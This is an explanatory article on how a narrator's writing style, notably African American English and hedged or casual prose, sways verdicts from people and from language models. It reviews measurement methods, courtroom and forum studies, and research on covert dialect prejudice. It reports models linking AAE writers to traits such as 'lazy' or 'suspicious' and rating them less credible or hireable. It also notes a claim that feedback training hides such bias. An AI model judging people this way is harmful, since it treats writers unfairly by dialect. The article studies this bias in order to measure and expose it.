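# How a narrator's writing style affects the moral verdicts of language models

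## The question, the terms and how the effect is measured

People describe quarrels, complaints and misdeeds to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a judgment. The model judges from the text alone, and writing style varies with age, schooling, region, class and ethnic background. Researchers therefore ask whether the judgment changes when the same conduct is described in a different style.

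Take a small invented case. Someone borrows a brother's car without asking, damages it and keeps quiet. A teenager might tell it like this:

> so i took my brothers car to get food while he was sleeping and didnt ask him. then i scraped the door on a pole in the parking lot. i put the car back and didnt say anything and he didnt find the scratch til two days later. now hes mad and wants me to pay for it. am i wrong??

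Someone with a university education, writing with care, might put it this way:

> While my brother was sleeping, I took his car to buy food and did not ask him. I then scraped the door against a pole in the parking lot. I returned the car and said nothing, and he did not find the scratch until two days later. He is now angry and wants me to pay for it. Am I in the wrong?

And a speaker of African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own regular grammar that mainly Black Americans speak, might write:

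> While my brother was sleeping I took my brother car to get food and ain't ask him. Then I had scraped the door on a pole in the parking lot. I put the car back and ain't say nothing, and he ain't find the scratch till two days later. Now he mad and want me to pay for it. Am I wrong?

All three writers took the car, hid the damage and face the same demand. If the verdict depends only on what they did, it should be the same each time. But wording can also be evidence about the writer. None of the three versions mentions an age, but the first sounds young, and a judge might expect less of a sixteen-year-old than of a forty-year-old.

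The AAE version follows attested rules. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide built on recorded speech, documents "ain't" for "didn't", the possessive without -s, the doubled negative in "ain't say nothing" and the absent "is" in "he mad". Speakers do not drop "am", so the closing question keeps it. The "had" in "I had scraped" marks an event in the story, not an earlier past, a use that APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE describes in narratives. A rewriter who relies on stereotype can easily change the meaning. For example, "I be taking my brother car" means that the narrator takes the car again and again, because "be" marks a habit in AAE. People of all ages speak the dialect, and APiCS traces the impression that it is teenage slang partly to early research that concentrated on adolescent boys.

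### Terms

The narrator is the person who tells the story, usually also a party to it. The verdict is the model's judgment of who is at fault or what someone is owed. Register is the way of writing that suits a situation, such as formal or casual. The same person uses different registers in a text message and a job application. A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, and it has its own casual and formal registers. The AAE version above is also casual, so comparing it with the educated version changes both dialect and register. To isolate the effect of dialect, a researcher would compare it with a casual version in mainstream English.

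A guise is a version of a text written in the style of a given group. A matched-guise test presents the same content in different guises and compares the judgments. Lambert and colleagues first developed the method with human listeners. Experiments on language models usually obtain their guises by counterfactual rewrite, in which a person or, more often, another language model rewrites a text to change its style but keep every fact. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite each of 3,000 consumer complaints in 36 guises that combined age, place, education and social class. Rewrites sometimes change facts despite the instruction to preserve them, and this unintended change is called fact drift. A good rewrite changes the delivery, meaning vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness.

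### The verdicts of r/AmItheAsshole

Several experiments take their stories and verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe their own conflicts and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Readers comment with a verdict and their reasons, and the comment with the most votes decides the judgment, according to WHYY's public-radio report *What’s fueling the rise of AITA*. A bot labels the post after 18 hours.

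For many purposes, the only distinction that matters among the five labels is whether the narrator gets any blame. To capture this distinction, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) sorted four of the labels into two groups in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Let V be 1 when the verdict blames the narrator and 0 when it clears them. The shares below come from *amitheasshole flairs*, a count of the bot's labels between November 2022 and early April 2023.

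| Label | Meaning | Who is at fault | V | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The narrator | 1 | 16% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | The narrator and the others | 1 | 4% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 0 | 72% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 0 | 5% |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict yet | none | 2% |

Readers cleared the narrator in about three-quarters of posts, so a random sample from the forum contains mostly stories in which they thought the narrator did little wrong, and relatively few like the one about the car.

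Reducing five labels to two makes answers easier to classify consistently. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort models' free-form advice into the five categories, the raters agreed on the category for 66.1% of answers and on whether the answer implicated the narrator for 88.7%. However, V misses some real changes. A move from NTA to NAH still clears the narrator but no longer blames the other person. In the same study, 42% of the verdicts that changed after an edit to the story kept the same two-way label.

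### Group gap and individual instability

Suppose a researcher has a set of stories and puts each one to a model in guise a and in guise b. V(x,a) is the outcome for story x in guise a. Two averages over the stories summarise the result:

group gap = average of [V(x,a) − V(x,b)]

individual instability = average of |V(x,a) − V(x,b)|

A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of the same story. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group gap but add up in the instability, because its formula drops the sign. The absolute value of the gap therefore can't exceed the instability, and the two are equal only when all flips go in the same direction.

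Suppose that changing the guise from b to a flips the verdict towards blame in 40 of 1,000 stories and away from blame in 35. The instability is (40 + 35) / 1,000, or 7.5%. The group gap is (40 − 35) / 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. An auditor who reported only the gap would call the model nearly even-handed, although 75 narrators got opposite verdicts in the two guises.

Real systems can behave much like this. In the complaints that Priest held back for the final test, each style group's rate of monetary remedies was within 0.5 percentage points of its comparison group's, yet two style versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. The two figures measure different things, and as Priest points out, their ratio does not show which harm is worse.

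Low figures for the gap and instability are reassuring only if the model's verdicts depend on the facts. A model that clears every narrator would score zero on both measures. Careful studies therefore include a positive control, which changes a fact that ought to matter. In the car story, for example, the brother might have agreed to the loan beforehand. If the verdict stays the same after that change, its consistency across writing styles means very little.

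### The noise floor

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same text sent twice can get two different verdicts. The noise floor is how often that happens. If a model blames the narrator of a story with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero when the model always gives the same verdict and 50% when it blames the narrator half the time.

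Suppose the model in the example has a noise floor of 6%. About 60 of the 1,000 stories would then change verdict if the researcher sent the identical text again, and the 75 flips exceed that by only about 15. Chance can easily move such a count by seven or eight, so an excess of 15 is only suggestive.

It would be tempting to conclude that style hardly matters to this model. The algebra does not support that. For any yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that

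expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two guises + d²

where d is the change that the guise makes to the probability of blame. Because the effect enters as a square, small and moderate effects almost vanish. Imagine a hard case in which the model blames the narrator in 45% of runs in one guise and 55% in the other. Two runs in the same guise disagree 49.5% of the time, and two runs in different guises disagree 50.5% of the time. A ten-point shift in the chance of blame has raised the flip rate by one point.

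The 15 extra flips could come from 60 stories in which the guise shifts the probability of blame by 50 percentage points, up in half of them and down in the other half (60 × 0.5² = 15), or from 15 stories in which it reverses the verdict every time. A single run per guise cannot distinguish these possibilities from each other or from chance, so each story needs repeated runs in both guises. The floor also needs to be measured in both, because subtracting the floor of only one guise can give a negative result even when style has an effect.

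Direction is easier to test. If style has no effect, each flip is as likely to go towards blame as away from it. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 35 would then occur by chance about 64% of the time, so the example gives no reason to believe that either guise attracts more blame. With 75 flips, the split would have to reach 47 to 28 to be significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation, McNemar's test, needs only one run per guise, but it can't detect effects that cancel out across stories.

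Bellibatlu and colleagues put sixteen invented patient cases to six models up to ten times each, with nothing changed between runs, and found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%. On their main model, the floor ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution over controlled drugs, a question they had posed without any criteria. Models are usually asked "Who is in the wrong?" without criteria too, so moral verdicts may well be among the noisier ones. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed the disagreement between runs in three of the four models they ran on their own machine. Answers from a model they reached through a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testing at zero also has a drawback if the public uses the model at a higher temperature, because at zero a small change that moves the probability of a verdict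 across 50% flips the verdict every time.

Subtracting the noise floor can reverse the ranking of two models. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of models that assess call-centre staff, reports a flip rate of 10.88% for deepseek-r1 and 5.41% for claude-4-sonnet. Their floors were 9.00% and 1.33%, so claude-4-sonnet had the larger excess over its floor, at 4.08 percentage points compared with 1.88 for deepseek-r1.

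The conclusion also depends on how a study defines its noise floor, meaning how much verdicts vary across identical runs. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to Reddit stories, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts flipped. Their average floor was 8.3%, and they attributed most of the flips to noise. That explanation fits DeepSeek V3, with 8.2% flips and a floor of 13.4%, much better than it fits GPT-4.1, with 7.3% and 3.9%. Their floor is the share of stories on which three identical runs did not all agree. When one of the three verdicts differs, only two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the chance that any two runs differ is about two-thirds of the reported floor, or roughly 5.5%. The 7.5% flip rate is above that, so even trivial edits seem to have some effect.

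### How style could reach the verdict

If a style effect survives these checks, the model may still have misunderstood the text. For example, stressed "been" in AAE places an event in the distant past. A narrator who writes "I been told him about the scratch" means that they confessed long ago, which matters when assigning blame. Writing doesn't show the stress, so a model could read the sentence as "I've told him" and base its verdict on a mistake about the timing. Researchers can look for such errors by having the model restate the events before it judges them.

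A model can also get the facts right but infer from the style that the narrator is, for instance, young, poor or Black. Its learned associations with such people from training may then affect the verdict. Style matters here only as a clue to identity, so explicitly stating the narrator's age or occupation should weaken the effect if it contradicts the clue.

Alternatively, the wording may affect the verdict directly, without any guess about the writer. Polished prose could make a claim look better founded because polished prose and well-founded claims appeared together in the training text. One result from Priest suggests this. When asked about the writers, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the guises "young" and 92% "college", although half were meant to sound old and half were meant to sound like people with only a high school education. Its decisions still varied with the writers' style,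 even though it barely distinguished between them when asked. This is evidence against an inference that the model can report, but an inference could still affect the decision without appearing in an answer.

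## How people judge others by the way they speak and write

Psychologists and linguists were testing how delivery affects human judgment decades before language models were asked for verdicts. Most of their experiments used recorded speech and asked listeners what they thought of the speaker. Few asked who was at fault, and the two answers can differ, as when a juror thinks a witness is uneducated but still believes the testimony.

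### One speaker, two languages

Lambert and colleagues ran the first matched-guise test in Montreal in 1958–59 and published it in 1960. They recorded four men who spoke English and French almost perfectly, each delivering the same message in both languages. The listeners were English- and French-speaking students (130 in all, according to Kircher's 2014 paper *Thirty Years After Bill 101*). They thought they were hearing eight different people, and rated each voice on six-point scales for traits such as intelligence and dependability.

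Both groups, including the French speakers, rated the English voices more favourably. Students' ratings were only weakly related to their attitudes on other measures. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the listeners shared a citywide stereotype, in a city where English speakers held a disproportionate number of the well-paid jobs.

*Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963) pointed out that all the English recordings were in middle-class Montreal English, but one man spoke a lower-class rural French and another spoke Parisian French. The listeners in the comparison may therefore have reacted to class as well as language.

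Preston repeated the experiment with eight educated speakers, half of them women, and 172 students. The general preference for English no longer held. English-speaking listeners tended to favour the men in English but the women in French. French-speaking listeners mostly rated Canadian French below English, and European French above it. With one exception, every comparison also produced almost twice as many significant differences between two speakers of the same kind as between the two languages. One voice therefore represents a group poorly. The same caution applies to an experiment that relies on one or two rewritten texts.

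People can continue to associate a language with high status after the conditions that gave it that status have changed. In 2007, thirty years after a Quebec law made French the main language of work and education, Kircher tested 147 young Montrealers and found that they still gave English a higher status than French. Kircher attributes this mainly to the usefulness of English worldwide and does not claim that the sample represents the city.

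### Powerful and powerless speech

The best-known courtroom experiments come from a group at Duke University. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *The Power of Language*, recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, and looked for styles that recurred among the witnesses. They called one of these styles "powerless", because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Women also used it more than men. It combines five features:

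- hedges, such as "I think", "it seems like" and "sort of"
- hesitation forms, such as "uh", "um" and "well"
- polite forms, such as "sir" and "please"
- question intonation, meaning a rising pitch at the end of a statement
- intensifiers, such as "very" and "definitely", used so often that they lose their force

"Powerful" speech has few of these features. When a lawyer asks how long the ambulance took, a witness using powerful speech answers "Twenty minutes." A witness using powerless speech says "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes."

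The researchers had a man and a woman each record a passage of real testimony, originally given in the powerless style, in both styles. The witness had been riding in an ambulance with a critically ill neighbour when it collided with a car. The patient died, and the family sued. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one of the four recordings and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
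|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerless style lowered every rating. All the differences were significant at the 5% level except the first one for the woman, which narrowly missed it.

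Conley and colleagues describe the facts in the two versions as identical, which is almost true. "It seems like it was about twenty minutes" is less certain than "twenty minutes", so a juror has some reason to rely on it less. But that is no reason to rate the woman as less intelligent, and her ratings fell furthest on intelligence.

The effect might well be smaller for a written account. About half of the features that distinguished the woman's powerless recording from her powerful one were hesitation forms, and people leave out most of their "uh"s and "um"s when they type. Question intonation is also lost unless the writer adds a question mark, but hedges, intensifiers and polite forms remain.

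The group also tried to remove the effect by repeating the experiment with three sets of jury instructions. The first was standard, the second added that people have different styles of speaking, and the third also described features of the powerless style and warned that they might be only a habit. None significantly reduced the effect. For the male witness, the gap in how convincing he seemed was 2.21 points with the standard instruction and 2.57 with the most specific one. Even the most specific instruction let jurors decide whether a witness's style should affect how much they believed the witness. A plain order to disregard style might have worked better, but Conley and colleagues doubt it, because jurors in other studies seldom obeyed instructions to ignore information they found useful.

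More formal speech did not always help. Some witnesses tried to speak more formally than they could manage, a style the researchers call hypercorrect. One ambulance attendant turned "three days" into "seventy-two hours" and described a woman who had only been unconscious as "comatose". In a further experiment, students rated a witness 3.19 for being convincing when he used ordinary formal speech, but 2.05 when he used hypercorrect speech. His competence rating fell from 2.19 to −0.09. Conley and colleagues think that listeners punish people who talk as if they had a higher social status than they do. A more charitable explanation is that a medical worker who misuses "comatose" gives listeners some reason to doubt his competence. In either case, an experimenter who turns a casual story into stiff, inflated prose may make the narrator less credible, and could mistake the result for an effect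 of education.

Another of their experiments suggests that listeners use style as a clue to things they can't observe. A male or female witness gave either long answers to a few questions or short answers to many. Despite their legal training, law students rated the woman's competence at 2.40 when she gave long answers and 0.18 when she gave short ones. Undergraduates favored long answers from the man but not from the woman. The researchers' analysis suggested that listeners took the format as a sign of what the lawyer thought of the witness, and adjusted their own opinion to match.

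### When a confident style counts against the speaker

*Expertise in your midst* (Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt, 2010) found that the value of powerful speech depends on the speaker's status. The researchers varied an expert's status and the style in which the expert shared specialist knowledge. High-status experts were more likeable and influential when they spoke powerfully, while low-status experts were more likeable and influential when they spoke powerlessly. Liking statistically accounted for at least part of the influence. The researchers advise experts with low-status characteristics to make their expertise known before they adopt a powerful style.

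A Canadian rape trial, *R v. Wagar*, shows the harm that the expectation of a match can do. The complainant spoke assertively, which on the Duke results should have made her more credible. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich (2017), in *She was quite capable of asserting herself*, argue that it made her less credible because she came across as too assertive to be a victim. This is an interpretation of one trial, and it can't be tested by rerunning the trial with a more hesitant complainant. But it fits the experiment by Loyd and colleagues, where the expectation came from low status rather than from the role of victim.

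If an assertive style helps some narrators and harms others, the two effects could offset each other in the average difference between assertive and hesitant guises. To detect them, an experimenter would have to analyze narrators who claim to be victims separately from those who admit to doing something.

### Mock jurors and African American English

In *Dialect on trial*, Kurinec and Weaver (2019) asked mock jurors for a verdict. The jurors read a summary of a criminal case and heard a recording of a defence witness or, in a second study, of the defendant. The speaker used either AAE or General American English, and the researchers presented him as either Black or White. In the second study they also varied the evidence, so that it favoured the prosecution, the defence or neither.

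Dialect directly affected both impressions and verdicts. In both studies, jurors thought the AAE speaker less professional and less educated. More surprisingly, when the evidence favoured the prosecution, jurors were more likely to convict a defendant who spoke General American English, and they found him less credible. Kurinec and Weaver suggest a "black sheep" effect, in which people are harsher towards wrongdoers from their own group.

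AAE led towards conviction only along an indirect route. It predicted a worse overall evaluation of the speaker, and worse evaluations went with more guilty verdicts. An indirect effect like this can coexist with a direct effect in the opposite direction:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of dialect on evaluation × effect of evaluation on verdict)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AAE lowers defendants' average evaluation by half a point and that each lost point raises the conviction rate by 8 percentage points. AAE then indirectly raises the conviction rate by 4 percentage points. If it also lowers the rate by 6 percentage points in other ways, defendants who speak AAE are 2 percentage points less likely to be convicted overall, even though they are evaluated worse.

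The evidence for the indirect route is also weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the dialect but could not assign the jurors' evaluations of the defendant, so some jurors may have thought worse of him because they had already decided he was guilty.

In *Language on Trial*, King and Rickford (2023) summarise the study as finding AAE speakers less credible, "ultimately yielding more guilty verdicts". Their summary omits the result in the opposite direction.

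The manipulation in the second study may have been weak. The defendant's recording had roughly half as many AAE features per word as the witness's in the first study, and 56.4% of those who heard it thought he was speaking standard English. Jurors who correctly identified both his race and his dialect did show a bias against AAE, convicting the AAE speaker more often when the evidence favoured the defence. This result also needs caution, because dropping jurors according to how they perceived the recording can undo the balance that random assignment created.

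In *Dialect on Trial* (Dunbar, King and Vaughn, 2024), participants heard a Black man describe his weekend in either AAE or mainstream English, and half of each group were told that the clip was an alibi. Those who heard the AAE version thought he had a worse character and was more prone to crime, less educated, lower in social status and more stereotypically Black. Dialect directly affected opinions of the man, and researchers have since looked for the same associations in language models. Kurinec and Weaver's results leave open whether such opinions would change a verdict.

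### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watchman in Florida, killed Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager who was walking back from a shop. Rachel Jeantel, a 19-year-old friend of Martin's, had been on the phone with him for most of the encounter. She testified for almost six hours at Zimmerman's trial in 2013. The jury deliberated for more than sixteen hours and acquitted Zimmerman. According to King and Rickford, Jeantel's testimony played no part in the deliberations.

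Jeantel spoke AAE, and much of the public commentary treated her speech as broken English. Rickford and King (2016), in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, showed that her speech was highly systematic, with a possible Caribbean influence. She said that Martin was "at the back of his daddy fiancée house", with no possessive -s on either noun. She left out "is" in "where he at" but kept it at the end of "the area that his daddy house is", where the grammar of AAE requires it.

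The jurors seem to have had trouble understanding and believing Jeantel. Juror B37 told Anderson Cooper that she had never heard some of the phrases Jeantel used, and she said no when he asked whether she found Jeantel credible. The transcript also records a juror interrupting to ask whether Jeantel had said that the man was following Martin "again" or "still", a detail that matters in a case about a pursuit.

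Misunderstanding of this kind is common even among professionals. King and Rickford describe a study in which Taylor Jones and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia, all certified as at least 95% accurate. The reporters transcribed only 59.5% of AAE utterances correctly and could correctly paraphrase only 33%. Such errors can change what a person appears to have said. In a recorded call from a California jail, a speaker said "I'm fitna be admitted", which means "I'm about to be admitted". The police transcript has "I'm fit to be admitted", which turns a remark about timing into something like consent.

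Misunderstanding and prejudice can reinforce each other, so they are not separate explanations. In research by Donald Rubin, which King and Rickford also discuss, listeners rated the comprehensibility of the same recorded voice differently depending on whether they saw a picture of a white or an Asian face. Some of the difficulty people report with a dialect may therefore come from what they expect of its speakers. If prejudice made the jurors discount what Jeantel said, philosophers would call it a testimonial injustice.

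No one knows how much her dialect affected the verdict, because no jury heard the same evidence in mainstream English. Rickford and King list other obstacles, including her voice quality and institutional racism. The prosecution might also have had a better chance if it had charged manslaughter instead of murder.

### Blame on r/AmItheAsshole

Posts on r/AmItheAsshole resemble what people send to chatbots more closely than courtroom testimony does. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (Zhou, Smith and Lee, 2021) used 22,795 of these posts to test a theory from moral psychology that people blame "agents", who do things, and spare "patients", to whom things happen. The narrator is the agent in "I scraped the door" and the patient in "he shouted at me".

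The results supported the theory, but only weakly. Narrators made up 50.2% of the agents in posts where readers blamed the narrator, and 48.2% in posts where readers cleared the narrator. For patients, the figures were 23.2% and 23.8%. The differences are statistically significant because the sample is so large.

The passive voice produced a bigger difference, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. Earlier experiments had suggested that victims seem more responsible when they are the subject of a passive sentence, as in "I was threatened by my brother". On the forum, narrators who were cleared were the subject of 45.8% of the passive constructions in their posts, compared with 37.4% for narrators who were blamed.

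Zhou and colleagues also tested how well such features predict the verdict. Given one post where the narrator was blamed and one where the narrator wasn't, a simple statistical model using only post length ranked the pair correctly 57.6% of the time. Counts of agents, patients and verbs raised this to 58.7%. A model using the words themselves, which also reflect what the story is about, reached 66.7%.

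Zhou and colleagues conclude that the way a narrator describes events appears to influence blame, but their data could equally be explained by the narrator's conduct. Someone who took a car, scraped it and hid the damage has more of their own actions to report than a brother who was asleep at the time, so guilty narrators will tend to appear as the person acting, whatever their writing style. The researchers also mention the possibility that narrators who feel guilty describe events differently and readers respond to the self-blame.

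Xi and Singh, in *The Blame Game*, found the same pattern for agents and patients in 32,696 later posts and examined many other features. Readers were less likely to blame narrators who described themselves in sad words, and more likely to blame them if the whole post had a negative tone. Men received more blame than women, whether they told the story or appeared in it. Men and women may post about different conflicts, so here too the conduct may explain much of the difference. Xi and Singh call their analysis of gender and age more suggestive than conclusive.

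Xi and Singh's result on hedging is the opposite of what the Duke experiments found. Posts with more hedges attracted less blame, with the odds of blame about a third lower for each unit of hedging (odds ratio 0.66). The size of that effect means little in practice, because they measure hedges as a share of all words, and a full unit would take a post from no hedges to nothing but hedges. The direction is also uncertain. The p-value is 0.04, and chance alone would produce two or three results that strong among the more than fifty features they report.

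If the pattern is real, it need not contradict the Duke findings, because the same hedge could make a story less believable and its narrator easier to forgive. Jurors depend on a witness for the facts, and hedges make the facts seem less certain. Readers of r/AmItheAsshole usually have only the narrator's account and mostly judge the conduct it describes. A narrator who writes "I think I may have overreacted" gives them less reason to be harsh.

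## What language models associate with speakers of a dialect

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the low opinions of AAE speakers that people show in experiments. Asking a model directly about AAE speakers reveals little, because companies train their models not to give insulting answers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted the matched-guise test into a method they call matched-guise probing, in which the prompt never mentions race or dialect.

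### Matched-guise probing

The method has four steps:

1. Take a text in AAE and a version of it in mainstream English. One of the tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each text into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as: A person who says "[text]" tends to be
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
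4. Compare the two probabilities for each word and average the result over all pairs of texts.

The score for a word x is

association of x with AAE = average of log [ P(x after the AAE text) / P(x after the mainstream text) ]

A positive score means that the AAE version makes the word more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lazy" has a probability of 3% after an AAE tweet and 2% after its counterpart. The score for that pair is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Common words don't automatically score higher, because whatever makes a word likely in general raises both probabilities and cancels out in the ratio.

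The ratio also doesn't show how likely the word is. Probabilities of 0.03% and 0.02% give the same 0.41, although a model with those probabilities would almost never call either author lazy. The score shows whether the dialect makes the word more or less likely, but not how often a user would see the effect.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into mainstream English, plus a sample of tweets in both varieties that did not match in meaning. The unmatched tweets are more realistic, since people who write differently also tend to write about different things, but a difference in what the models associate with them could come from the topic instead of the dialect. The two sets gave similar results, and the main figures pool them.

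The researchers tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest dates from 2023, so all are several generations behind the models people use now.

### Traits and jobs

The adjectives came from surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. The five that GPT-2 associated most with AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with the dialect covert and those with the named group overt.

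The models' covert associations most resembled the answers to the oldest survey. On a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 answers and 0.23 against those from 2012, where chance would give 0.16. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in an experiment. That comparison is uneven because the surveys openly asked people about a named group, while the models reacted to a text. People's unguarded reactions to AAE may well have been worse than their survey answers.

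The AAE tweets also contain casual spellings such as "cus" and "feelin", which the mainstream versions correct, so some of the effect could come from register. To check, the researchers tested eight features one at a time, including habitual "be", "finna" and the omission of "is" or "are". Each evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others. A general bias against dialects, or against any departure from mainstream English, could not adequately explain the results. AAE grammar itself therefore seems to contribute to the effect.

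The second study replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, occupations with a stronger link to AAE tended to have lower prestige, but the link explained only 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5, the newest model in this analysis, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

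### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had stronger covert stereotypes but weaker overt ones. The larger models were also better at predicting AAE text, which suggests that they understood it better. Size may not be the only cause of these differences, because the largest size group, above ten billion parameters, contained none of the GPT-2, RoBERTa or T5 versions and so also differed from the others in how its models were built and trained.

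The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Participants in earlier surveys had scored how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. The average score of the top five overt adjectives rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The average for the top five covert adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

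Hofmann and colleagues say that the training teaches models to conceal their racism. "Conceal" implies an intention, but the result can be explained without one. They also offer a simpler explanation, that developers knew about open racism and removed it but had no measures against covert racism. A person rating a single answer would be unlikely to notice that the model gives a worse answer to the same message in another dialect.

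### Newer models

More recent models still react to the dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each written in both AAE and mainstream English. The gaps below are the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for mainstream English, averaged over the models.

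| Judgment | Gap in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Attended university | −6 | 14 of 19 |
| Poor | +8 | 16 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |

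The two largest gaps, for "professional tone" and "educated speaker", are the weakest evidence of prejudice because both terms partly describe register, and the AAE versions included casual forms such as "gon'" and "-in'". The share of "yes" answers fell by 69 points for "educated speaker" but by only 6 for having attended university. However, the university figure could not have fallen much if the models seldom answered "yes" for either version.

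The gaps for intelligence and credibility are harder to justify, because the introductions came from a pool of bland statements such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home", which give no reason to think one version's author less intelligent. Only 121 of the 304 combinations of model and judgment showed a statistically significant gap, but with so few texts, a non-significant result may mean only that the test was too small.

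*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, by Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), is a smaller replication with 15 pairs of texts and more mixed results. The researchers asked three models to describe each text's author with three adjectives from a list of six. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 3 mainstream texts and 10 AAE texts, and "intelligent" for 14 mainstream texts and 7 AAE texts. Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, chose "intelligent" almost equally often (15 mainstream, 14 AAE), but chose "lazy" for 3 mainstream texts and 8 AAE texts. When the models had to choose whether the author was a software engineer or a janitor, Claude Haiku chose janitor for 8 mainstream texts and 14 AAE texts. Phi-4 Mini chose janitor for 2 texts in each dialect.

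Another question was whether the model would trust the author with an important task. Phi-4 Mini answered yes for 8 mainstream texts and 4 AAE texts, and Llama 3.2 for 11 and 7. With 15 pairs, a difference of four is weak evidence. Even if the answers differed in only four pairs, and all four favored the mainstream text, a split that uneven in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

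Some of the pairs also differ in more than dialect. "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word and, through habitual "be", describes regular tiredness instead of one tiring day. Other pairs differ only in casual spellings such as "tryna". The gaps therefore combine the effects of dialect, register and, in some pairs, meaning.

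One result shows that a model can connect the dialect with race. When asked to suggest names for the writers, Claude Haiku gave names such as Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone only to those who wrote in AAE.

### Rating texts side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the model one text at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs to test what happens when a model sees both versions together. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, arranged in opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness.

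They report the differences as Cohen's d:

d = average difference in score ÷ standard deviation of the differences

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The unit is the standard deviation of the differences, not a point on the five-point scale. If that standard deviation were half a point, for example, a d of 0.6 would mean an average gap of 0.3 points.

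When the models rated tweets separately, they favoured mainstream English on nearly every trait. The effects were among the largest for articulation, at about 0.59 to 0.69 across the models, and below 0.2 for determination. When the mainstream and dialect versions were shown side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effects rose by 52% on average and were large for every trait except determination. The other two models' effects also grew on most traits. Additional Llama models still favoured mainstream English, but side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase their effects when the prompt did not name the dialect.

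Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences and treat any value above zero as a sign of covert bias. Like individual instability, this measure needs a noise floor, because random variation in the ratings can push it above zero. They used the most common of five ratings, which reduces the noise but does not remove it, so Cohen's d is more trustworthy here.

The amplification probably occurs because two versions of one tweet differ only in form, so a model scoring them together has no other basis for scoring them differently. Describing a quarrel to a model and asking who was wrong is closer to the separate condition, while pasting in both parties' accounts is closer to the side-by-side one, although real accounts would also differ in content. Mixing dialects may also have widened the gaps in Törnberg's figures, because those models received texts in batches of ten that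 contained both.

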